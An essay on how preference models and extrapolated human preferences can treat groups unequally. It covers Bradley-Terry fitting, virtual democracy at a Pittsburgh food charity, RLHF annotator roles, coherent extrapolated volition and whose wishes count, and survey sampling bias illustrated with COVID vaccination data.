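# Bias in extrapolated human preferences: who is asked, who is left out, and what stands in for group membership

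## What a preference model is and how it can be biased

A preference model is a formula or trained network that predicts which of two options a person, or a whole population, would prefer. People build them because they cannot put every decision to a vote. A charity dispatcher may have to place more than a hundred donations in a day, and a chatbot produces more answers than any panel could read. So people collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a model to them, and apply it to cases that nobody has judged. Some writers on advanced AI want machines to go further and act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

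This extrapolation can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. The people who answered the questions may differ from the people affected by the results. Even an ordinary attribute like driving time may track race or income so closely that a rule based on it effectively treats people differently by race or income.

### From comparisons to decisions

The work has five stages: collecting comparisons, fitting a score to them, predicting new cases, combining different people's preferences, and acting on the result. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, divide the work into four stages and treat each as a choice about values, starting with who gets asked and ending with when to override what people said they wanted.

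An invented food bank, with made-up figures, illustrates the stages. It serves a city where 80% of residents belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. Its managers need a rule for sending out deliveries and offer residents two, "shortest trips first" and "greatest need first", neither of which mentions either group. In the majority group, 55% favour shortest trips, compared with 20% in the minority group. Delivery sites are on average a 10-minute drive away in majority districts and a 25-minute drive away in minority districts.

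To build a preference model, the food bank's staff would show a resident pairs of delivery sites and ask which should get the next load. Each site comes with a few attributes, say driving time and the local poverty rate. The usual next step gives every site a score, a weighted sum of its attributes, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The Bradley-Terry formula does this as follows, where a and b are the scores of sites A and B:

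P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose one resident's weights are −0.1 for each minute of driving and +0.05 for each percentage point of poverty (these numbers are also invented). Site A is 10 minutes away in a district with 15% poverty, so it scores −1.0 + 0.75 = −0.25. Site B is 25 minutes away in a district with 35% poverty, so it scores −2.5 + 1.75 = −0.75. The formula gives 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.47), so the resident would pick site A about 62% of the time. If the weight on poverty were doubled, the resident would instead pick site B about 62% of the time.

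To fit the model, software searches for the weights that make the resident's actual answers as probable as possible. With those weights, the model can score any site, including one that opened after the survey.

A linear score, which adds up a few weighted attributes, can predict people's choices at least as well as a modern language model. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, fitted linear scores to people's choices between transplant policies. For the 13 participants who had also explained their choices in writing, the linear scores correctly predicted 82% of new answers. Language models given both the answers and the explanations correctly predicted at most 79%.

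### Virtual democracy in Pittsburgh

Virtual democracy applies this method to collective decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes it as learning a model of each voter, predicting how the voters would rank the options in a new case, and feeding the predicted rankings into a voting rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) reports an early and very large trial on self-driving cars. It used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website, where visitors decide whom a car should spare when an accident is unavoidable. The researchers combined the individual models into a single summary because consulting a million of them would take too long in an emergency. The individual models were also weak, since about 13 comparisons per person are too few for accuracy,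 as *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out.

When decisions are slower and there are fewer voters, it is possible to model each person more fully. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with pantries, shelters and similar organisations, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers had chosen recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing an alternative with 23 people: donors, volunteers, staff of recipient organisations and employees of the charity.

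Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of hypothetical recipients, who differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and a few other attributes. The researchers fitted a linear score to the answers with the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise around each score. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose between that rule and the fitted model. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

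The two methods could give different results for the same person. One employee's hand-written rule favoured poor areas, but her answers to the pairs ranked travel time near the top, because concrete pairs made her think about the day's logistics. She kept the model fitted to her answers. It is hard to say which of the two was her real preference, and a project that used only one method would not have found the conflict.

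For each incoming donation, the program ranks all eligible recipients once per participant and combines the rankings by Borda count. With three options, a person's top choice earns two points, the middle one earns one and the last earns nothing. Kahng and colleagues favour this rule because it tolerates prediction errors. The food-rescue models predicted about 90% of pairwise answers correctly, and the team proved that random errors rarely reverse the order of two options when their true Borda scores are moderately far apart. A human dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

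Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 through the program. The bottom half of recipient organisations got about 20% of the donations, against 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the receiving areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The median trip shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the charity had worried that spreading donations more fairly would lengthen trips. Both measures probably improved because the dispatchers had relied on memory and their choices left room for improvement in both fairness and distance. These results come only from the replay, as the team had not yet run the program in the field.

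Developers of language models follow much the same steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model then scores new answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The main difference is that nobody holds a vote to combine the preferences. Developers usually pool all the raters' comparisons before fitting, so one score has to stand for everyone, and how the fit handles disagreement between groups matters a good deal. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes one exception, a system in which reward models capture individual people's views and a welfare function combines them. Direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without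 a separate reward model. It still has to weigh one person's answers against another's, so the Stanford slides place it in the same pipeline.

### Two meanings of "extrapolated"

Statistical extrapolation, the only kind discussed so far, predicts the preferences of people nobody surveyed, or preferences about cases nobody was asked about. It is also spreading through online politics. Polis and similar platforms, which host deliberation among thousands of participants, increasingly use models to fill in missing votes, according to *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026). *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores language models as "digital twins" of individual voters. Such predictions may be poor, but they are about real preferences, so somebody can check them by asking the missing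 person. Zilberstein and colleagues did a version of this by asking each participant ten extra questions after fitting, and the fitted scores matched about 76% of the answers.

Idealising extrapolation estimates what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better or reflected longer. Everyone does this in its mildest form, such as when a friend asks for orange juice and you bring lemonade because it's all the refrigerator has. The example is from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on the most ambitious form of the idea.

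Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a very powerful AI act on what humanity's idealised wishes agree on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what everyone would want if they had the facts, arguments and self-knowledge they lack. The AI leaves a matter open if these idealised wishes scatter. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one of 60%. Arbital adds that CEV is too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

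The more a prediction idealises a person, the harder it is to check. Fred can open the box, so we can check a prediction of what he would choose if he knew what was inside. But nobody can interview a Fred who has weighed every moral argument, so there are no held-back answers to compare with that prediction. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people helping a friend should stop if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. People also dispute whether idealising would remove prejudice along with ignorance.

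### Respondents and affected people

Respondents are the people whose preferences go into the model, and affected people are those whom the resulting decisions help or harm. The two groups overlap in the invented food bank example, where some of the residents who answer the survey also eat the food, but they barely overlap in other settings.

A preference model can be unfair to respondents even if the decisions never affect them, because it may represent some people's preferences less accurately than others'. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a third option never changes the relative odds of choosing the first two. The Stanford slides give a hypothetical example of reviewers for a scientific conference, some so overloaded that their preferences depend on which other papers they have to review. After two papers on one subject, they find a third less appealing. The formula fits these reviewers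 badly, and the slides argue that they are disproportionately junior people and carers. A model can also represent respondents' preferences accurately but give them little weight. One volunteer in Pittsburgh noticed that the charity's employees put little weight on income, poverty and access to food, the attributes she cared about most. She still called the program fair, but she trusted the charity less.

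Kidney exchange is an example of the other kind of unfairness. These schemes swap donors among patients whose own willing donor is incompatible. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. The project turned the answers into weights for breaking ties between equally large sets of transplants. Working on the site gave the workers no stake in the outcome. According to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey of the field, early tests suggested that patients and donors with blood-group combinations in low demand would lose most, while the chances of many others would not change. Noothigattu and colleagues also object to the weights because, if people prefer a young patient to an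 old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that society gains nine times as much from treating the young one.

A narrow set of respondents does not always lead to bad results for the people affected, though. All but one of the Pittsburgh participants were white, and staff of the recipient organisations stood in for the people who eat the food. The charity had no contact details for these recipients, and the researchers judged that the recipients knew too little about how deliveries worked. In the replay, poorer areas still got more food. The heart-transplant study drew its 26 respondents from academic communities. On average, they gave the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities a weight of only 0.09 out of a total of 1. The policy that Zilberstein and colleagues derived from those weights still raised that rate from 58.8% to 66.2% in a simulation on 2019 data.

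The narrow sample does affect how to interpret the study's main result. The new policy achieved 95% of the best attainable value, compared with 66% for current American practice, but "value" here is based on the preferences of those 26 people. Patients on the waiting list might weigh survival against waiting time quite differently, and the 95% score would not reflect that difference.

### Bias relative to a standard

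*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may suit Pittsburgh well but the rest of the United States badly. Danks and London also allow that a developer might skew training data on purpose, departing from present statistics to meet a moral standard.

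The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a similar account in his book *Bias*, which defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this too broad. For example, a basketball referee who always misapplies the same rule, equally often against both teams, departs systematically from the norm, but he is incompetent, not biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects instead to the neutral, uncritical sense of "bias" that Kelly relies on.

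For preference models, bias is better defined more narrowly, as an unjustified difference between groups. This definition excludes the referee, because both teams suffer equally, and calling a model biased is still a criticism. The difficulty is then deciding which differences are unjustified.

Suppose the invented food bank adopts a rule of shortest trips first, and the minority districts, which are 25 minutes away, get fewer deliveries per hungry household. A manager who thinks the job is to move as much food as possible per hour of driving will find the difference justified. A colleague who thinks equally hungry households deserve an equal chance of a delivery will call it bias, even if the two agree on every number. The opposite rule, greatest need first, would also produce a group difference if the minority districts are hungrier. It would send them more food per head, and few people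 would call that bias.

The survey alone cannot supply the missing standard, because the two groups disagreed about whether distance or need should come first. Letting the citywide total decide assumes that a headcount is the right way to settle a question on which the groups' interests diverge. That assumption may well be defensible, but its defence has to come from outside the data, in law, the charity's stated purpose or moral argument.

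Influence over the model needs a justification too. All but one of the Pittsburgh participants thought that voting power should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of it to the charity's employees and 11% to donors. With three employees and six donors in the study, one employee counted for about eight donors. The participants reasoned that employees knew the whole operation, while donors were no longer involved once the food had left the building. Nearly all of them, including donors, put donors last or tied for last. An equally large gap between majority and minority residents at the food bank would also need a justification, and knowledge of the operation could hardly provide one.

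## Choosing whose preferences count

In the Pittsburgh food-rescue model, donors had a small say, and the people who eat the food had none of their own. Someone has to decide who gets a weight before anyone can argue about how large the weights should be. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing, a legal term for the right to take part in a court case. Here it means having one's views counted in the procedure.

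### Decisions that come before the procedure

Baum discusses AI systems, such as CEV, that would follow society's combined ethical views. Designers like the idea because it seems to spare them from imposing their own values, or from thinking about ethics at all. Baum replies that designers can impose less of their own values but can't avoid imposing some, because society has no single combined view for a machine to find. The result depends on whose views count (standing), how designers find out what each person values (measurement) and how they combine the answers (aggregation). Some people defend these systems by arguing that crowds judge better than individuals, but deciding which judgments are better, like deciding what counts as bias, requires a standard from outside the crowd.

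How preferences are measured can change the answer even when the people stay the same. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The estimated rates ran from −6%, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains don't matter at all. Much of this spread seems to come from the method used. How preferences are combined matters as much. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a small, very active group taught it to be obscene. Giving each user an equal vote might have produced a more acceptable bot.

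Deciding who has standing can also change the result, as the invented food bank shows. Of every 100 residents, 44 in the majority group and 4 in the minority group favour shortest trips, so greatest need wins by 52 to 48. If the managers count only citizens, and half of the minority residents are not citizens, 90 people are counted. Their preferences are unchanged, but shortest trips now wins by 46 to 44.

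The managers might try to avoid responsibility for the boundary by putting it to a vote. If everyone votes for whichever boundary helps their preferred delivery rule, the 90 citizens would refuse to admit the others by 46 to 44, while all 100 residents would admit them by 52 to 48. So each electorate would choose the boundary that defines it. Baum says designers cannot leave these decisions to the procedure because someone must first decide who votes on the boundary.

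### Could the public redraw the boundary later?

People have not always voted to protect their own advantage, which offers some hope. Baum gives the example of American women, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In the food bank, the vote would go the other way if just two of the 46 citizens decided that their neighbours deserve a say.

Yudkowsky relies on this kind of revision. He means CEV to be a starting procedure that can rewrite itself, so a procedure that starts from the wishes of living humans might later extend citizenship to chimpanzees. If an excluded group deserves a say, people who knew more and had thought longer should recognize that and include the group. For the same reason, he rejects starting with a separate AI-enforced sphere for each individual's wishes. People could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but once the rules between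 individuals were permanent, nobody could correct a mistake in them.

The reply works only if the people inside the boundary come to care about those outside it. Better information might lead them to care, but it might also leave the views of a comfortable majority unchanged. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with any that makes a good place to live. He also admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". An ordinary preference model gives people outside the boundary even less protection, since it contains no idealised public and its boundary changes only when actual people change it. A later correction also does not help those harmed in the meantime.

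### The contested cases

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) draws on political philosophy's two main principles for deciding who gets a say. One includes everyone who is subject to a decision, and the other includes everyone whom it affects. The principles can give different answers for people abroad, who may be affected by a decision without being subject to it. A self-driving car that learns its speed from its passengers gives no say to anyone who lives with the pollution, in the same country or another. The effect on pollution is not trivial. Baum cites a study in which a self-driving car's programming changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

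People without internet access may lose their standing by accident. If the only way to answer is through a website, they have no say, whatever the designers intended. (People who could answer but don't are a separate problem, one of sampling.)

Prisoners are usually excluded deliberately. Some democracies bar convicted felons from voting, and a designer might want to leave out violent or antisocial people for similar reasons. That requires a definition of "antisocial", and Baum points out that ideas of madness and deviance have changed dramatically over time. A ban can also have unintended effects. If one ethnic group has a higher imprisonment rate than another, excluding prisoners reduces that group's share of the electorate.

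Children are a much larger group, with about a quarter of humanity under 15 when Baum wrote. Young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so a chatbot that learned only from adults would have somewhat less tolerant views. Baum thinks the harm from leaving children out is limited because parents care a great deal about their children's interests. That is plausible for schooling or health, but less so for issues on which the generations disagree.

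Including people with severe cognitive disabilities is harder, because giving them standing doesn't reveal what they want. Yudkowsky discusses infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. A machine that extrapolated only from what is in a six-month-old's mind might find no wish to grow into a human adult, since that expectation belongs to the parents. He concludes that other people's wishes for the infant should matter too. The usual approach is to have a proxy answer on the person's behalf. A carer may be the best-informed proxy available but still have interests that conflict with the person's, so designers have to choose proxies as carefully as they choose whose preferences count.

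Future people need proxies too, and they could vastly outnumber us. If they are left out, the living may use up resources and leave them with the damage, because people tend to value later generations less than their own. But their proxies could outvote everyone alive if each future person got a full vote. AI systems would raise the same problem if they ever deserve standing, since anyone with enough hardware could copy one a million times.

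Baum's example for animals is a robot that manages livestock. If it learns only from farm managers, it may treat the animals worse than farmhands with some sympathy for them would. If it also learns from the animals' behaviour, it may find ways to reduce their suffering without reducing output, or it may conclude that they should go free. But nobody knows what it is like to be a cow, so the robot's interpretation of that behaviour would depend heavily on its designers' assumptions.

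### Why "all living humans"?

CEV's extrapolation base is the set of beings whose preferences it extrapolates. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the choice of base as one of the proposal's open parameters. He notes that "everybody" leaves open whether to count embryos, patients with severe dementia, each hemisphere of a split brain, the dead, the unborn, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. One option he considers is to start with living adults and let their idealised wishes decide whether to widen the base.

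On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues for including all humans now alive, even young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. He considers it worse to ignore powerless living people than to ignore the dead, because the living will have to inhabit the result. Relatives of those excluded might also object. Leaving anyone out would also complicate a simple boundary, and he wants one that people would settle on without having to negotiate, which game theorists call a Schelling point.

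He gives three reasons for leaving animals out. First, we may be wrong about their moral importance, and a fixed rule would preserve the error, whereas idealised humans could still choose to protect animals. Second, idealised animals might have bizarre and dangerous wishes. Third, animals neither sponsor the project nor protest against it, so they are not part of the political bargain that makes equal votes for humans an obvious choice.

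Yudkowsky notes that the arguments from error and from dangerous wishes would equally justify counting only the AI's builders, since the builders might be wrong to include everyone else, and everyone else might have terrible wishes. His case therefore has to rest on the argument about bargaining, which is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the powerless. Like a pig, an uncontacted tribe does not sponsor the project or protest against it. He includes the tribe because excluding it would be unkind and because other people might object, and advocates for animals can give the same two reasons for including a pig.

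The bargaining argument also has problems on its own terms. A commenter on the same page lists rival rules, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that any of them stands out. The commenter adds that equal votes are an odd way to prevent a fight, because they take influence from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator who could start one.

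In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues by analogy against limiting CEV to humans. Most people would reject a version of CEV that extrapolated only the preferences of men, or only those of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. Idealised men might well care about women, but women's interests would count only as far as men happened to care about them. Moret argues that animals and future digital minds are in a similar but worse position under CEV, since humans already run factory farms for small benefits to themselves. He would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences.

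Moret also tries to stop anyone from exploiting the rule by mass-producing minds. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could create vast numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. His rule therefore has the AI act at each moment on the wishes of the beings who exist then, so new beings count only once they exist. The existing beings would foresee the effect of creating new ones and could refuse. This keeps the AI from taking that shortcut, but it doesn't stop a person from making copies before the AI is switched on.

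How much animals would be hurt by being excluded depends partly on the rule for combining people's wishes. Yudkowsky expects that a small minority strongly opposed to cruelty would be enough to protect them, since few people would gain much from cruelty once a superintelligence had made everyone rich. Bostrom fears that an ungenerous minority could block this protection if the AI acts only on broad agreement. CEV requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, so the outcome may depend largely on whether ending factory farming counts as preventing a harm or as imposing a way of life. Moret's proposal would at least give the animals some weight of their own in that dispute.

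### If most people's wishes are cruel

Including everyone is also dangerous. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines that 90% of people, even after idealisation, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. An equal vote would then lead to slavery, and fairness to the 90% would be a poor excuse for what happened to the slaves. He was more hopeful in his 2004 proposal, where he argued that anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with something nicer. Since a human mind imagined that nicer alternative, extrapolation might also find it in other people. This argument shows that some people can imagine something better, but most people might still not choose it.

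His later answer is a check by the project's contributors, which works as follows:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth.
2. It separately works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution. This second result can only approve or reject the first and cannot edit it.
3. After a rejection, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
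4. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI must also ignore any tactical thoughts about the later stages, so that the contributors' CEV cannot reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one. The fallback filters wishes but keeps everyone in the base. Yudkowsky sees a certain justice in it, because someone who thinks it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain about being disregarded.

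A veto gives a very unusual group some power, though much less than a free choice would. Baum notes that AI developers are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. If their idealised wishes share a blind spot, the check will let through results that the blind spot hides. It would block slavery only if the contributors are kinder than the other 90%, as the thought experiment assumes.

A few malicious people can matter under the wrong bargaining rule. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding this problem in a scheme that gives everything to one randomly chosen person if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and anyone outside that 1% would create a good future if chosen. If everyone else values a good future at 1 and hell at −100, their expected value when negotiations fail is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Because this is slightly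 worse than nothing, they would do better to give the 1% the entire future in exchange for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules the scheme out. Excluding the 1% would also solve the problem, but changing the bargaining rule avoids having to decide who is malicious.

A selective base would extrapolate the preferences of only a chosen few, such as Nobel Prize-winning scientists. Reading a few hundred minds is easier than reading eight billion, and similar people are more likely to agree, so the procedure would give a clear answer more often. But the agreement would come from leaving out those who disagree. Winning a physics prize is also little evidence of kindness, and there is little need to select for intelligence if idealisation is supposed to supply it. If eight billion minds are too many to read, choosing a few hundred by lottery from all humans would reduce the work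 just as much, without anyone having to define a superior person.

### What the people asked are for

Most builders of today's preference models recruit hundreds or thousands of annotators, people who compare or label a system's answers, rather than trying to extrapolate the preferences of all humanity. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whom to recruit depends on what the annotators are for.

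Designers can use annotators to apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than they have time to label themselves. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators using a soft threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. Annotators used this way don't need to be representative. Any unfairness comes from letting the designers decide, and recruiting more varied annotators while rejecting those who disagree with the designers would only hide it.

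Annotators can also supply evidence. To check whether a drug dose is correct, designers should ask people who know about drugs. To learn whether a community finds a word offensive, they need a representative sample of that community or people who know its views well. For evidence about harm, a varied panel matters more than a proportional one, because people often notice dangers to their own group that outsiders miss. A proportional panel of 100 would include about one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and one person can't report everything that might hurt that group.

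In Coyne's third role, the annotators have authority, like a small legislature. Their answers bind the designers because of who the annotators are, even when the designers think the answers are wrong. Coyne argues that this requires annotators who are a random or representative selection from the public, and designers who have agreed to be bound by their answers. He recommends it for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer. He would leave matters of style to the company.

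These roles can conflict. A company cannot claim public authority for its annotators and also dismiss those who disagree with it. Coyne warns that such a claim makes annotators appear responsible for harm even though the company keeps control. He suggests different procedures for different kinds of question, though someone still has to decide how much weight each procedure gets.

The distinction also casts doubt on whether employees in Pittsburgh should have had such a large say. Their knowledge of the whole operation is a good reason to trust their evidence about routes and storage, but a weaker reason to give them authority over whether poor districts should come first, because that is not a question about logistics.

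### Manipulating who counts

So far, this section has treated whose preferences count as a question for well-meaning designers. Baum (2024) examines how people might manipulate society's combined values, and counts any action that changes those values in the actor's favour as manipulation. He sorts the methods by what they change and when.

| | While designing the system | Once the rules are fixed |
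|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies; choose a defensible boundary because it favours you | Kill rivals, keep them from voting, sterilise them, or mass-produce supporters |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation or forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Draw the voting districts to suit yourself | (Baum treats later changes as redesign) |

Choosing a defensible rule for a bad reason may be the hardest of these to detect. There are respectable arguments for counting all living people, for counting only adults, and for counting future generations. A designer can work out which rule gives the result they want and then sincerely cite the arguments for it. Baum compares the outcome to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate.

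After the design stage, people can still use violence to manipulate whose preferences count. The Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black Americans from voting, and many countries have forcibly sterilised members of particular groups. Baum adds a hypothetical case in which one country spends its money on AI and another on weapons. The first builds a superintelligence that will follow the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the second country's values. Violence over a food bank's decisions is far-fetched, but the incentive for it grows with the power of the system.

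Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, so not all of it is bad. He considers three ways to tell good manipulation from bad: by existing democratic law; by its effect on standing, measurement and aggregation; and by an independent moral theory. The second can fail to rule out murder, because if only living adults have standing, leaving murder victims out of the count isn't an error. If a dictator makes the laws, democratic law doesn't forbid the killing either, so calling it wrong requires an independent moral theory. Baum takes this as a reason not to build an AI's ethics on combined preferences alone.

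Some of this manipulation has already happened. Baum argues that without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger part of humanity and perhaps most of the population of the Americas. They tend to value nonhuman life and future generations more than other populations do. Giving each living person an equal vote therefore under-represents those values and in effect rewards the killers' side with extra votes. Baum concedes that nobody can say exactly how large the missing population would be, partly because imported diseases might have killed many people even if the settlers had meant no harm.

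The same thing can happen without violence. Suppose the invented food bank sent few deliveries to minority districts for years, and half of the minority households moved away. The managers now ask everyone left in the city. Of every 90 people, 46 favour shortest trips. The managers got the same result when they refused to count non-citizens, but this time they have excluded nobody. They could count each remaining minority resident twice, which would restore the 52 to 48 result for greatest need. To justify that, they would need to estimate how many households would otherwise have stayed, and to judge that driving them out was wrong. A vote among the remaining residents could not fairly decide whether it was wrong, because the people with most reason to object have left.

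## Drawing and weighting the sample

Suppose the managers of the invented food bank decide that every resident counts, citizen or not. Across the whole city 48% favour shortest trips, so greatest need should win. The managers survey residents and get 1,000 usable replies, 950 from the majority and 50 from the minority. The replies from each group accurately reflect that group's views, with 55% of the majority and 20% of the minority favouring shortest trips. Yet the raw result is 53% for shortest trips (0.95 × 55% + 0.05 × 20%), so the wrong rule wins. This happens because the minority makes up a fifth of the city but only a twentieth of the sample.

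### How a sample loses people

Suppose the staff started from a perfectly fair list of 5,000 residents, 4,000 in the majority and 1,000 in the minority, and surveyed them by email, using steps they could defend as ordinary practice. They had working addresses for 3,800 majority residents and 500 minority residents. The survey could not reach the rest, which survey researchers call a coverage problem. Of those reached, 1,000 majority residents and 80 minority residents replied, and the others count as non-response. Finally, the staff discarded replies from anyone who failed a test of careful reading in English. This removed 50 majority residents, or 5% of those who had replied, and 30 minority residents, or more than a third.

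Heavy non-response is common. *Barriers to vaccine acceptance in the adult population of mainland Finland, 2021* uses a survey sent to 10,105 people, about a fifth of whom replied. Young people, people with less education and people outside the cities were underrepresented among those who replied.

Some surveys have no list to sample from, and people who hear of the survey choose whether to take part. This is called self-selection, and the Moral Machine website collected its millions of judgements about self-driving cars this way. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), who ran the site, reported in *The Moral Machine Experiment* that most users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Older people were therefore a minority of users, though as pedestrians they have at least as much at stake in whom a car spares.

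Quality filters can also select annotators directly by their opinions. OpenAI's agreement threshold, which Coyne describes, could remove a careful annotator with unusual views as readily as a careless one.

### Why more replies do not help

It is natural to hope that a big enough survey will wash these problems out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually won't, with a formula for the error of a sample average:

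sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that replied, and σ, the standard deviation of opinion, measures how much people's opinions differ. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between a person's opinion and whether they replied.

To derive the formula, we score each resident's opinion 1 if they favour shortest trips and 0 otherwise, and define R as 1 for residents who replied and 0 for the rest. The sample average equals the citywide average of the product of R and opinion, divided by f, the citywide average of R. Subtracting the population average of opinion leaves the covariance of R and opinion, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. The derivation doesn't depend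 on the sampling method, so the formula is exact for every sample in which the recorded answers are true.

If the food bank's city has 100,000 residents (another invented figure), then f is 0.01, the middle term is 9.95 and σ is 0.5. A ρ of only 0.011 is then enough to produce the survey's error of 5.25 points. That correlation, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, makes the 1,000 replies about as accurate as 90 from residents picked at random.

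If ten times as many people replied in the same proportions, the raw result would still be 53%, and the 10,000 replies would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 90. But the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.0, so the managers would be much more confident in the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Random selection works because it keeps ρ small, around 1/√N for a population of N people. That is about 0.003 in the food bank's city and below 0.0001 for the Americans who voted in 2016. Volunteering doesn't make ρ shrink as the population grows, so self-selected samples do worst with large populations. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With that correlation, replies from 1% of all eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a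 random sample of 400.

The same arithmetic applies to the Moral Machine. If its 1.3 million respondents were treated as a sample of roughly five billion adults, and ρ were only 0.001 for some question about whom to spare, their average answer would be about as accurate as that of 260 adults chosen at random. Nobody knows the true ρ, and it can't be calculated from the replies alone, because they all come from people in the sample. Measuring it requires an outside record of the true average among all adults.

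COVID-19 vaccination provided one, because American health authorities counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the official count:

- Delphi–Facebook took about 250,000 replies a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 its estimate of how many adults had had a first dose was 17 points too high.
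- Household Pulse, a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 replies per round, was 14 points too high.
- Axios–Ipsos, a poll of about 1,000 people, was 4 points too high, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

In April, the Facebook survey was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been. Its organisers had said it was meant for comparing places and times, and that readers should treat its overall levels with caution. But in March, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official ranking (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). The survey's ranking had improved a good deal by May, though its overall error was larger then.

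Surveys outside the United States had the same problem. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a large non-random survey, which typically had 25,000 replies and was off by 37 points on average, with a designed survey that had 2,700 replies and was off by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys against the vaccination rate for adults under 60. The error was larger than chance would explain in 29 of them, and 24 of those overestimated the rate.

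A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small and medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. Axios–Ipsos differs in how it recruits, drawing its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and giving people without internet access a tablet and a connection. There is no official count of what people want from a food bank or a chatbot, so a preference survey could be 17 points off without anyone finding out.

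### Who supplies feedback for language models

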